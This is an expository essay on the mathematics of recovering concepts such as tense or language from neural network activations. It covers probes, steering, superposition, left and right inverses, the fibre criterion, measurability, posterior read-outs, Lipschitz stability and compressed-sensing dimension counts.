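# Recovering concepts from neural network activations: inverse maps, identifiability and dictionary learning

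## Activations, latent factors and what recovering a concept means

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and continues until the last list gives its answer. For a language model, the answer is a probability for each possible next word. The lists between the input and the answer are the network's activations. A single activation may hold thousands of numbers, and people can seldom say what any one of them means. Recovering a concept from an activation means computing, from those numbers alone, the value of some property of the input, such as the language of a text or the tense of its verb. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to describe the internal workings of neural networks in terms people can follow, do this routinely, but they do not always agree on what a success shows.

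### From input to activation

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines a layer as a map that sends a vector a to σ(Wa + b). The entries of the matrix W and the vector b are the layer's weights, which change during training and stay fixed afterward. The function σ is simple and nonlinear, and acts on each coordinate separately; a popular choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of the output is a neuron. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate such layers with attention layers that mix information between positions in the text.

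A language model splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer. Qwen 3.5-2B, the small model used in *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), has 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so it computes 240 vectors for a ten-token sentence. An analyst must choose which of these vectors, or what combination of them, to treat as the sentence's activation. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) uses the last token's vector at each layer. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) adds up the vectors of all the tokens at a layer and divides by the square root of the number of tokens.

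Once the layer is chosen, everything between the input and that layer is one fixed function, the feature map Φ, and the activation of an input x is z = Φ(x). *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the example of the first ten layers of an image classifier. Treating ten layers as a single function ignores what each layer does, but that doesn't matter if the only question is what information z still contains.

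### Latent factors and concepts

The sentence "The film was wonderful" is in English, in the past tense, and favourable. Changing one of these at a time gives "Le film était merveilleux", "The film is wonderful" and "The film was dreadful". We can imagine a writer who chooses a language, a tense and a sentiment, then applies a rule G, the generator, that turns those choices into a sentence. The choices are called latent factors because a reader sees only the sentence. If u denotes the latent factors, the sentence is x = G(u) and its activations are z = Φ(G(u)), so the composite f = Φ∘G maps latent factors to activations. Real sentences need many more factors, such as topic and wording. If we hold those fixed and allow two values for each of the three factors above, there are eight sentences and at most eight distinct activations.

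Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, build a theory of neural representations on the same pair of maps, but they concede that the generator is a "somewhat controversial" assumption. Few people would claim, for example, that critics draw a tense and a mood before they write. According to Klindt and colleagues, the weaker view that one can extract properties from the data is more widely accepted. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take this view when they treat "mentions a dog" as a function of the input. A concept can therefore be a function c of the latent factors or of the input itself. It may coincide with one factor, such as tense, or combine several, such as praise in the past tense. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*,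 also distinguish a concept from its values. Tense is a concept, and past is one of its values.

The two views differ on sentences like "The actors hit every note", which reads the same in the past and present tense. If tense is a latent factor, it had a definite value, but G did not preserve it, and no calculation on the sentence can recover it. If tense is a function of the input, the sentence has no definite tense.

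Recovery also depends on the data distribution, meaning which inputs occur and how often. If all the praise in a collection of reviews were in the present tense and all the complaints were in the past tense, a calculation that detected only sentiment would get every tense right. But it would mislabel "The film was wonderful" as present tense. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue for similar reasons that a claim about how a network represents a property has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, property and dataset.

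### Probes and directions

A read-out, or decoder, is any function g that takes an activation and returns a value for the concept. The most common kind is a probe, which is trained on labelled examples. To build a probe for tense, for example, researchers record the activations of sentences whose tense is known, fit a classifier to them, and score it on held-out sentences. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of z by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

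Kim and Lee trained linear probes to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese in six models, using 5,000 training sentences per language. Average accuracy ranged from 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. On token embeddings, which do not yet depend on the rest of the sentence, the probes did no better than guessing. After one transformer block, their accuracy was 93% or more. Replacing the linear probes with small nonlinear networks changed average accuracy by half a percentage point or less in five of the models and raised it by about 4.5 points in GPT-OSS-20B. Klerings and colleagues tested probes for tense on 281 English sentences. In each of two models, the probe at the best layer had an F1 score of 1.0, the maximum on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

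Results like these encourage people to describe concepts as directions in activation space, the space ℝⁿ of all vectors of n numbers. A "direction" can be either a set of probe weights or a vector added to an activation to change the model's output, a technique known as steering. In Levine's example, the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", suitable probe weights can predict from the last activation that the subject is plural. Adding a suitable steering vector to the same activation can make the model favour "are" over "is". Both are lists of n numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that they behave differently under a change of coordinates. If one coordinate of every activation is multiplied by ten, the steering vector's entry for that coordinate has to grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the probe's weight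 has to shrink tenfold. Probe weights that detect a concept are therefore not enough to determine how to change it.

Steering can also give evidence that the network uses a direction, which a probe cannot do because, as Levine notes, it may succeed by picking up something merely correlated with what the network uses. Srivastav found, for each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, one direction that separates English activations from Chinese ones, and added multiples of it while the model was responding to English prompts. With a large multiple at layer 18, the share of Chinese characters in the output reached 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector of the same length. Klerings and colleagues changed the tense of freely generated sentences in 94% and 96% of cases in their two models, but had much less success when they prompted the models to repeat a given sentence.

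### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. In the form that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, it holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers only some. Counterexamples refute the strong version. GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some". Researchers therefore have to check particular cases, and the result can depend on how they word the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records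 of Othello games, in which linear probes scored between 62% and 75% when classifying a stone as black or white, but 99% when classifying it as "mine" or "yours".

Published results suggest that each of the three factors in the film reviews is represented along a direction. Besides the results on language and tense, Lee and colleagues list film-review sentiment among the features that others have found along a direction, in GPT2-small and two Pythia models. If all three factors were represented this way in one model, the eight activations would sit at the corners of a box, possibly a skewed one, with one edge direction for each factor. This is an extrapolation, because the findings come from different models and different sentences.

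Brinkmann and colleagues partly tested whether tense keeps the same directions across languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, and selected the 32 directions that most influenced a probe for each grammatical concept in each language. The sets for the same concept overlapped by up to 50% between languages. So changing present to past probably moves the activation in partly the same way in French as in English.

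Klerings and colleagues found that their directions for tense and for aspect (the grammatical difference between "she drove" and "she was driving") were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that separate concepts have perpendicular directions, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in spaces of thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues report this objection to similar findings.

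A space of 2,048 dimensions also has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis, also due to Elhage and colleagues, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, and that this works because few features are active on any one input.

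Features that share dimensions interfere when they are active together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Let "dog" equal 1 when a text mentions a dog and 0 otherwise, let "snow" do the same for snow, and suppose that each is 1 independently with a small probability p. Store z = dog − snow. A positive z means a dog and a negative z means snow. Reading the sign of z fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p², so this read-out becomes nearly perfect as p falls. But the best linear read-out accounts for only half of the variance of either feature, however small p becomes. An activation can therefore contain a concept even if a linear probe for it scores poorly.

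### Three questions about a map back

The claim that one can recover tense from z might mean three things: that a function from z to tense exists, that such a function is stable and simple enough to be informative, or that someone could find it without knowing the tense of any sentence. The first does not imply the second, and the second does not imply the third.

Requiring only that a function for recovering the concept exists is a weak condition. A function that returns the right tense for every input in the data exists as long as no two inputs of different tense have the same activation. For eight distinct activations, a lookup table is enough. The condition can still fail if the generator has already removed the difference, as with the actors and their notes, or if the layers up to the chosen point map a past and a present sentence to the same vector. We can state the condition exactly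 using left and right inverses.

Suppose the past and present versions of each sentence gave activations that differed only in the ninth decimal place. A map back would exist, but a little rounding would ruin it. Simplicity matters for another reason. The words "The film was wonderful" settle the tense, so a read-out powerful enough to reconstruct the words from z and then parse them would report the tense correctly. Its success would show that z retains the text, but very little about whether the network itself had computed the tense by that layer, because the read-out might have done all the parsing. Lee and colleagues mention that in 2019 Hewitt and Manning, who were looking for sentence structure in activations, kept their probe linear to stop it from learning to parse on its own. How simple a read-out should be is a matter of judgement, and the dog-and-snow case shows that insisting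 on linearity can miss things.

Probes also need labels, which are often missing because nobody has annotated the data or because nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. The analyst then has only activations, and these may not be enough to recover the factors. Suppose two latent factors are independent standard Gaussian variables and f rotates the pair by an unknown angle. Rotating back by the same angle would recover both factors exactly. However, Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that such a rotation leaves the distribution of the pair unchanged. No number of unlabelled activations can therefore reveal the angle.

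In that example, the inverse map exists and is stable and simple. The only difficulty is the lack of labels, since a few activations with known factor values would be enough to determine the angle. A similar problem occurs in practice. Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can return very different sets of concepts.

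Language, tense and sentiment are not Gaussian, and stronger assumptions about the factors can remove the freedom to rotate them, but some ambiguity remains. Forré shows that in a linear model of independent factors, one can always reorder the factors, rescale them or shift their zero points, and adjust the rest of the model so that the observed data stay the same. For the film reviews, a method without labels could at best return three coordinates in no particular order. Someone would have to read the sentences to find out which coordinate was tense and which end of it was the past.

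## When a concept is a function of the activations

To recover a concept exactly, we need a read-out g that returns the right value for every input, except possibly on a set of probability zero. Whether such a function exists depends on the map f from latent factors to activations, the concept c and the distribution of the latent factors, not on the size of the probe or how long it is trained. For example, if the only latent factor is a number u and the only activation is f(u) = u², an activation of 0.09 could come from u = 0.3 or u = −0.3. The activation therefore determines the size of u but may not determine its sign.

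### Left and right inverses

A left inverse of f is a function h that recovers the latent factors u from the activation f(u), so h(f(u)) = u for almost every u (all u outside a set of probability zero). A right inverse is a function r that maps every attainable activation z to some latent factors that would produce it, so f(r(z)) = z.

A right inverse r exists because every attainable activation z has at least one preimage (a u with f(u) = z), and r only has to return one of them. For squaring, r(z) = √z and r(z) = −√z are both right inverses. Neither is a left inverse if u can have either sign. For example, squaring −0.3 gives 0.09, but √0.09 is 0.3. A left inverse h requires f to be one-to-one on some set of probability one, because h can return only one value for each activation.

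The linear map that sends (u₁, u₂) to (z₁, z₂, z₃) = (u₁, u₂, u₁ + u₂) has more than one left inverse. One drops z₃, and another returns (z₃ − z₂, z₂). They agree on every activation the map can produce but disagree on (1, 0, 0), which the map cannot produce. The linear map that sends (u₁, u₂) to u₁ + u₂ has many right inverses, such as those that send z to (z, 0) or (z/2, z/2), but it has no left inverse if the two factors vary freely. A matrix M has a left inverse exactly when its columns are linearly independent, in which case the pseudoinverse, (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, is one.

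*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this to networks that convert activations into scores for named concepts and classify the input from those scores. If the activations fill an m-dimensional subspace, replacing the concepts with at least m random directions still gives scores that determine the activations with probability one. A sufficiently flexible classifier can therefore do well on meaningless scores. A left inverse guarantees only that the coordinates preserve all the information in the activations, not that they are meaningful.

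*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines a concept as a coordinate of a "measurable right-inverse" of the map from latent factors to activations. But its equation requires that applying the map and then the inverse approximately returns the latent factors, which describes a left inverse. The equation is the correct version, since the goal is to recover the factors. A right inverse always exists, so the definition as worded would make the sign of u recoverable from u² under any distribution. The paper also assumes that the generator is one-to-one on a set of probability one. That isn't quite enough, because the network may still send two different inputs to the same activation.

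Rocchi and colleagues add that the inverse is generally not unique. When f is known, this is true of right inverses, but left inverses are almost unique. Any two left inverses must both return u at f(u), so they can differ only on activations with total probability zero. If two approximate left inverses are each off by at most ε on average, they differ from each other by at most 2ε on average. The ambiguity that concerns Rocchi and colleagues arises because nobody knows the generator or can observe the latent factors.

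Researchers compute something like a right inverse when they search for an input that produces a given activation. *Readout Representation* (2025) describes this procedure, feature inversion, as minimising the mismatch between the features of a candidate input and the target features. A candidate that matches perfectly produces the target activation but is not necessarily the original input, because other inputs may produce the same activation.

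### The criterion

Usually we want to recover one concept, not all of u. A layer could lose the wording of a film review but keep its tense. Then f has no left inverse, but tense is still recoverable. We can state when this happens using the fibre of f over z, which is the set of all u with f(u) = z. For squaring, the fibre over 0.09 is {−0.3, 0.3}.

A read-out g with g(f(u)) = c(u) for almost every u exists if and only if c is constant along the fibres of f on some set D of latent values that has probability one. This means that c(u) = c(u′) whenever u and u′ are in D and f(u) = f(u′).

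Suppose first that g exists, and let D be the set of u for which g(f(u)) = c(u). D has probability one by assumption. If u and u′ are in D and have the same activation, then c(u) = g(f(u)) = g(f(u′)) = c(u′), so c is constant on the part of each fibre that lies in D.

Now suppose that D exists. For each activation z that comes from a point of D, let r(z) be one such point, and set g(z) = c(r(z)). For other activations, g can take any value. For any u in D, the point r(f(u)) is also in D and has the same activation as u, so c has the same value at both, and g(f(u)) = c(u). On activations from D, the read-out is thus c∘r, a right inverse followed by the concept, and every choice of r gives the same values.

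If c(u) = u, so that the "concept" is the entire list of latent factors, the criterion requires each fibre to contain at most one point of D. So a left inverse exists exactly when f is one-to-one on a set of probability one, apart from a question of measurability that we take up below. *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (Reynolds, 2026) proves the version without probabilities for any set D and any target. It concludes that if the target varies within a fibre, changing the estimator will not help. One needs either more information or an assumption that excludes part of the fibre.

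Take the eight film reviews in two languages, two tenses and two sentiments, and suppose that some layer gave "The film was wonderful" and "The film was dreadful" the same activation, and did the same for the other three pairs that differ only in sentiment. The eight reviews would then produce four activations, each shared by two sentences. Language and tense would be constant on each fibre and therefore recoverable, but sentiment would not. The two readings of "The actors hit every note" share a fibre in any network, because the input text is the same. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same limit for networks that control robots, since these networks receive information about the state of the world only through observations.

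The definition needs D because, without it, the condition would only be that c(u) = c(u′) for almost every pair with the same activation. Two values of u drawn independently from a continuous distribution have the same square with probability zero, so every concept would meet that condition, including the sign of u.

The criterion also doesn't test whether the network uses the concept. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows this with a construction. It starts with a network that computes a representation and then an output from it. Any property of the input can be appended to the representation as an extra coordinate that the output stage ignores. The new network gives the same output as the old one on every input, but a probe can now read the property perfectly from the representation.

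### Squaring under different distributions

Let u be uniform on [−1, 1] and let z = u². The size |u| is the same at both points of each fibre, and √z recovers it. No read-out recovers the sign, even with probability one. Suppose one did, and let D be the set of probability one on which it is correct. The distribution is symmetric, so −D also has probability one, and so does D ∩ −D. D therefore contains some nonzero u together with −u. These two points have the same z but different signs, so the read-out cannot be correct at both. Given z, the two signs are equally likely, so the best possible read-out of the sign is right half the time.

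If we keep the same map but make u uniform on [0, 1], everything is recoverable. We can take D to be [0, 1], which contains one point of each fibre, and √z is a left inverse.

This case also shows why the preimages r returns must lie in D. If squaring is defined on the whole real line, −√z is a valid right inverse. If c is the sign, c∘r then gives "negative" for every activation except zero and is wrong almost every time, although the sign is trivially recoverable. The same could happen in feature inversion. A search over all possible inputs might find one that matches the target activation but could never occur in the data, and we could not infer the original input's tense or language from it.

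The set D can differ from the support, the region in which the distribution places its probability. Suppose a fair coin decides the sign of u. If it is positive, u is uniform on [0, 1]. If it is negative, u is minus a rational number between 0 and 1, drawn so that each such rational has positive probability. The support is all of [−1, 1], because the rationals come arbitrarily close to every point. But a uniform draw is irrational with probability one, so the positive irrationals and the negative rationals together form a set D on which squaring is one-to-one. The read-out takes √z and returns "negative" if it is rational and "positive" if not. It is correct with probability one, but it needs infinitely many digits of z, so it fails if z is rounded.

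Finally, let u be uniform on [0, 1] with probability 0.9 and uniform on [−1, 0] with probability 0.1. A read-out that ignores z and always outputs "positive" is right 90% of the time, though it has recovered nothing. Using z wouldn't help, because u is positive with probability 0.9 at every activation, just as it is overall, so its sign is statistically independent of z. A probe's accuracy therefore means little until one compares it with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

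### What measurability adds

The proof of the criterion assumed, without saying so, that the set of cases in which a read-out is right has a probability. This can fail for a function that picks one point from each of uncountably many fibres, if the choices are irregular enough. The usual remedy is to work with Borel sets and functions. A Borel set is one that can be built from boxes by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A function is Borel if, for every Borel set, the points it sends into that set also form a Borel set. All continuous functions are Borel, including the layers described earlier, and we can assume that f and c are Borel too.

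The Doob–Dynkin lemma gives a test for whether a concept c has a Borel read-out, meaning that c(u) = g(f(u)) for some Borel g. It has one exactly when, for every Borel set B of concept values, there is a Borel set A of activations such that c(u) is in B exactly when z is in A. Informally, c depends on u only through z. The sign of u fails this test when f(u) = u², because any condition on u² that holds for u also holds for −u and so cannot pick out the positive numbers.

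Taraldsen (2018), in *Optimal Learning from the Doob-Dynkin lemma*, gives short proofs of several versions of the lemma. If the concept has finitely or countably many values, the proof assigns each value a set that contains the activations exactly when the concept has that value. It then removes any overlaps between these sets and defines g to return the corresponding value on each. For a numerical concept, the proof approximates c from below by functions that take finitely many values, finds a read-out for each, and takes the limit of the read-outs.

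For vectors of real numbers, the lemma and the fibre criterion agree, even though only the lemma requires the sets A to be Borel. This follows from a theorem of Blackwell. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) gives a form of the theorem which implies that if f and c are Borel and c is constant along every fibre, then c meets the Doob–Dynkin condition. We can apply this with D in place of the whole space, because any set of probability one contains a Borel set of probability one.

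The Lusin–Souslin theorem gives the corresponding result for left inverses. If f is Borel and one-to-one on a Borel set D, then f(D) is a Borel set and the inverse map from f(D) to D is Borel. *A measurable equivariant Weierstrass theorem* (2026) states it in this form and refers to textbooks for the proof. The theorem holds for standard Borel spaces, which include ℝⁿ. Preston (2008), in *Some Notes on Standard Borel and Related Spaces*, gives it as an example of a useful result that does not hold for measurable spaces in general.

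When f may be many-to-one, the Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem provides a right inverse. *Complete Conditional Type Structures* (2023) states a version in which a Borel map from one such space onto another has a universally measurable right inverse, a slightly weaker property than being Borel. As *Pleasant extensions retaining algebraic structure, II* (2009) explains, a set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. A right inverse that is Borel everywhere need not exist, but once we fix the distribution of z, we can discard a set of activations of probability zero and have a Borel choice on the rest. Applying the theorem to f as a map from D onto f(D) gives the r that the proof needed, and c∘r is a legitimate read-out. Squaring doesn't need the theorem because it has a continuous right inverse,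 √z. More generally, *Intersection spaces and multiple transverse recurrence* (2021) states that a Borel right inverse exists whenever every fibre is finite or countable.

None of these theorems makes a read-out easy to compute. The function that tests whether √z is rational is Borel.

### When the activation leaves several values possible

The criterion allows no exceptions, so a little noise is enough to violate it. Suppose that tense contributes 1 for past and −1 for present to one coordinate of an activation, and that everything else about the sentence adds a Gaussian amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The network may be deterministic, but if we track only tense, the other factors act as noise. Every value of the coordinate can occur with either tense, so no read-out of that coordinate is exact. But if the two tenses are equally common, a read-out that classifies positive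 values as past and the rest as present is wrong only 2.3% of the time.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* relaxes the exact criterion by calling a concept "realized" in the activations if some read-out from a stated class recovers it up to a tolerance ε. The exact criterion is the special case where every measurable read-out is allowed and ε is zero.

A fuller answer replaces the inverse with the posterior distribution of c given z, which gives the probability of each concept value for inputs with that activation. Squires and Ravikumar define a concept extractor as this posterior. In the tense example, Bayes' rule gives odds of e^(8z) to 1 in favour of past, where z is the value of the coordinate. The probability of past is 99.97% at z = 1 and about 69% at z = 0.1. In the spaces considered here, a posterior always exists, and any two versions of it agree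 except on a set of activations with probability zero. If the activations are a one-to-one function of the concepts, the posterior assigns probability 1 to a single value, and the extractor reduces to the ordinary inverse. The concept c is exactly recoverable if and only if its posterior assigns probability 1 to a single value for almost every z.

When there is no noise, the posterior for u spreads its probability over the fibre. For squaring, let p be the density of u. Then the probability that u is positive, given z, is

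p(√z) / (p(√z) + p(−√z)).

This gives 1/2 for the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], 1 for the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and 0.9 for the lopsided mixture. *Latent Process Generator Matching* (Billera, Nordlinder and Murrell, 2026) collects the general results that justify such calculations, including the result that averaging the posteriors over all activations returns the original distribution of u.

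When one wants a single answer, the best one depends on how one scores errors. If every mistake counts equally, it is the most probable value. If the concept is a number and one scores by squared error, Taraldsen shows that the best read-out is the conditional expectation, the mean of the posterior. For u uniform on [−1, 1], the two points of the fibre are equally likely and their mean is 0, so the best read-out of u returns 0 whatever z is. Its mean squared error is 1/3. The right inverse √z has no error when u is positive and an error of 2|u| when u is negative, so its mean squared error is 2/3, twice that of ignoring the activation. But 0 isn't a plausible value of u unless z is 0, and someone who saw only the mean would not learn that |u| = √z.

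Accuracy can also understate how much information the activation contains. Squires and Ravikumar give a small example, restated here in terms of tense. Three quarters of sentences are past and one quarter are present. A past sentence produces activation A with probability 2/3 and activation B with probability 1/3, while a present sentence always produces B. Half of all sentences therefore produce A, and all of these are past. The other half produce B and are equally likely to be past or present. The best read-out is right 75% of the time, no better than always answering "past", even though activation A determines the tense with certainty. Observing the activation reduces the average uncertainty about tense from 0.81 to 0.5 bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In the mixture with 90% positive values, the uncertainty doesn't fall at all, because every posterior is the same.

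For these reasons Reynolds recommends returning a single value only if the concept is constant on the part of the fibre that the assumptions allow. Otherwise the output should be a set of possible values, a conditional distribution or a refusal to answer. He also separates what the data contribute from what the assumptions contribute. The activation 0.09 narrows u down to −0.3 and 0.3, and choosing 0.3 requires a further assumption, for example that u is never negative. Anyone who doubts that assumption can then see which part of the answer depends on it.

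A posterior depends on how common each value is in the data. The read-out for the lopsided mixture always outputs "positive", so it would be right only half the time on a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative values. An exact read-out, for which g(f(u)) = c(u) for every u in D, stays correct however common or rare each value in D becomes, provided that no probability moves outside D.

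## Inverses that survive noise, and how many dimensions they need

An exact read-out, such as the test for whether √z is rational, can depend on digits that nobody can measure. For example, two numbers between 0 and 1 can be encoded as one by interleaving their decimals, so that 0.27 and 0.91 become 0.2971. Reading alternate digits recovers both numbers, and this read-out is Borel. The same method can encode a thousand numbers as one, so requiring a Borel read-out does not by itself limit how many numbers a single dimension can encode. But changing the activation by one millionth can move a decoded number across almost its entire range. The activation 0.100000 decodes to 0.100 and 0.000, while 0.099999 decodes to 0.099 and 0.999.

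Finite precision limits how many messages the coordinates can encode. Shi and colleagues note that if each of n coordinates lies between −R and R, and we can only tell apart values that differ by at least δ, the coordinates can encode at most (1 + 2R/δ)ⁿ distinguishable messages. The bound goes to infinity as δ goes to zero.

### Two integers in one coordinate

Networks have no obvious reason to interleave digits, but they compute weighted sums all the time, and these can have the same problem. Let a and b be digits from 0 to 9, and let z = a + √2·b. Each pair (a, b) gives a different z, because otherwise √2 would be a ratio of integers, so a left inverse exists. But the closest values of z are only about 0.071 apart, for example 7 from (7, 0) and about 7.071 from (0, 5). If we decode by choosing the nearest attainable value, an error of 0.04 in z can turn (7, 0) into (0, 5), which gets both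 digits badly wrong.

For integers from 0 to 99, the smallest gap is about 0.005, between (99, 0) and (0, 70). It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the largest integer allowed. If a and b can be any rational numbers, the inverse still exists but there is no smallest gap. If they can be any real numbers in an interval, the fibres are line segments, so no inverse exists.

A linear read-out does poorly even without noise. Suppose a and b are independent and have the same variance v. Then z has variance 3v, and the best linear prediction from z explains 1/3 of the variance of a and 2/3 of the variance of b, whether the integers stop at 9 or at 99. Shi and colleagues show that when m uncorrelated features of equal variance share n dimensions, the fractions of variance that a linear read-out explains add up to at most n. Here they add up to one, the limit for one dimension.

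### Lipschitz inverses

A function h is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′ in its domain. An error of size η in the activation z then changes h(z) by at most Lη. Noise can also push z off the set of attainable activations, where the inverse h is not yet defined. Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees that h extends to the whole space with the same L, so the bound still holds. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) uses the theorem for this purpose.

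Any inverse on a finite set of activations is Lipschitz, so for discrete factors only the size of L matters. In the √2 example, L is about 121 for digits and about 24,000 for integers up to 99. For continuous factors, requiring L to be finite is enough to rule out tricks like interleaving. A result of Wu and Verdú implies that if k factors have a joint density and a Lipschitz decoder recovers them with probability one, the activation must have at least k dimensions. This holds for every measurable encoder, linear or not.

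If the feature map f is differentiable, its Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives, determines how much an inverse locally amplifies errors. For a small change Δ in the latent factors u, f(u + Δ) is approximately f(u) + JΔ. The singular value decomposition of J gives perpendicular directions in latent space and the factor σ by which J stretches each one. An inverse undoes the stretch by dividing by σ, which also divides the noise by σ. The worst local amplification is therefore 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, describes directions with small singular values as weakly observed and those with σ = 0 as unobserved.

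The map z = u² on [0, 1] has the exact left inverse √z. The derivative of u² is 2u, so at u = 0.01 the inverse multiplies small errors in z by about 50. This factor grows without limit as u approaches 0, so √z is not Lipschitz.

The Jacobian can also miss an instability. For example, the map from u to (cos u, sin u) wraps the interval from 0 to 2π − 0.01 around a circle. Its Jacobian has singular value 1 everywhere, but the two ends of the interval land about 0.01 apart, so the Lipschitz constant of the inverse is about 627.

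A better decoder can't remove this amplification. Suppose f is linear, with smallest singular value 0.01. A perturbation of size 0.1 can then turn the activation of one latent vector into exactly the activation of another 10 units away. If both vectors are possible, any decoder must be wrong by at least 5 units on one of them. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, use this argument to prove that a decoder that is very accurate on clean data must amplify some noise.

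This matters less if we only want to recover one concept. A read-out for tense does not have to invert the map along a weak direction if tense stays the same along it. If every past-tense activation is at least a distance d from every present-tense one, a nearest-activation read-out still gets the tense right when the noise is smaller than d/2.

### Counting dimensions without noise

Suppose that a layer stores m features in superposition as z = Au, where u lists the features' values and the i-th column of the n × m matrix A is the direction of feature i. Suppose also that u is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its entries are nonzero, and that the decoder knows A. (Learning A from activations is the harder problem of dictionary learning.) Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how large n must be to recover u from z in this setting. When m is larger than n, A has no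 left inverse on ℝᵐ, but it may have one on the k-sparse vectors.

For example, suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in the plane. The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third feature with value 1, or from the first two with values 0.6 and 0.8. If we know only one feature is active, it must be the third.

If recovery only needs to succeed with probability one, k + 1 dimensions are enough. For almost every A, the activations that a given set of k features can produce form a k-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces for two different sets overlap in at most k − 1 dimensions. If the active values have a joint density, the activation falls in such an overlap with probability zero, so it determines which features are active and their values. With only k dimensions, recovery fails because almost any k directions span the whole space, so every set of k features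 can produce every activation.

Wu and Verdú (2010), in *Rényi information dimension*, studied such limits for linear encoders and for Lipschitz decoders. Alberti, Bölcskei and colleagues (2018), in *Lossless Analog Compression*, generalised the result to random vectors that need not be sparse. For k-sparse vectors, they prove that for almost every A with n > k, a Borel decoder recovers u with probability one. They stress that they prove only that such a decoder exists. They also show that if the active values have a density and n is less than k, every decoder fails with probability one. The density assumption is needed because discrete values can be encoded in fewer dimensions, as when a single number stores two digits.

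Recovering every k-sparse vector takes 2k dimensions. If two k-sparse vectors have the same activation, A maps their difference to zero, and that difference can have up to 2k nonzero entries. All k-sparse vectors therefore have different activations exactly when every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent. This requires n ≥ 2k, and random directions satisfy this condition at n = 2k with probability one.

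These counts don't measure how much computation the decoder needs. According to *Deterministic Bounds for Restricted Isometry of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (2011), algorithms that use only k + 1 measurements have to search through every possible set of active features. With m = 16,384 and k = 40, there are more than 10¹²⁰ such sets.

They also don't establish how noise affects the decoder's accuracy. Wu and Verdú (2011) proved that for almost every A with n > k, there is a decoder that succeeds with high probability and turns an activation error of size η into an answer error of at most a constant times η^(1−k/n). For k = 40 and n = 41, the exponent is 1/41, so reducing the error bound tenfold requires measuring the activation 10⁴¹ times more precisely. With n = 80, the exponent is 1/2, and the same reduction requires measuring it only 100 times more precisely.

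The same paper gives a formula for a Lipschitz constant that some decoder can achieve when m is large and both k/m and n/m stay fixed. With m = 16,384, k = 40 and the paper's scaling of A, the constant is about 10¹²⁵ for n = 41 and about 10⁵ for n = 80. Better decoders may exist, and the paper leaves open whether the constant has to grow this fast as n approaches k.

### Stable recovery by a convex program

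With somewhat more dimensions, a decoder can be both stable and practical. The usual condition on A is the restricted isometry property, which *Compressed Sensing Beyond the IID and Static Domains* (2018) defines as follows. For a sparsity level s, let δₛ be the smallest number such that

(1 − δₛ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Au‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖u‖²

for every s-sparse u. The matrix has the property of order s if δₛ is less than 1. Multiplying by A then roughly preserves the lengths of s-sparse vectors.

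Stability requires the restricted isometry property at order 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse vectors can have up to 2k nonzero entries. If δ₂ₖ < 1, the singular values of any 2k columns are at least √(1 − δ₂ₖ), so two k-sparse vectors a distance r apart have activations at least √(1 − δ₂ₖ)·r apart. The inverse on k-sparse vectors therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/√(1 − δ₂ₖ).

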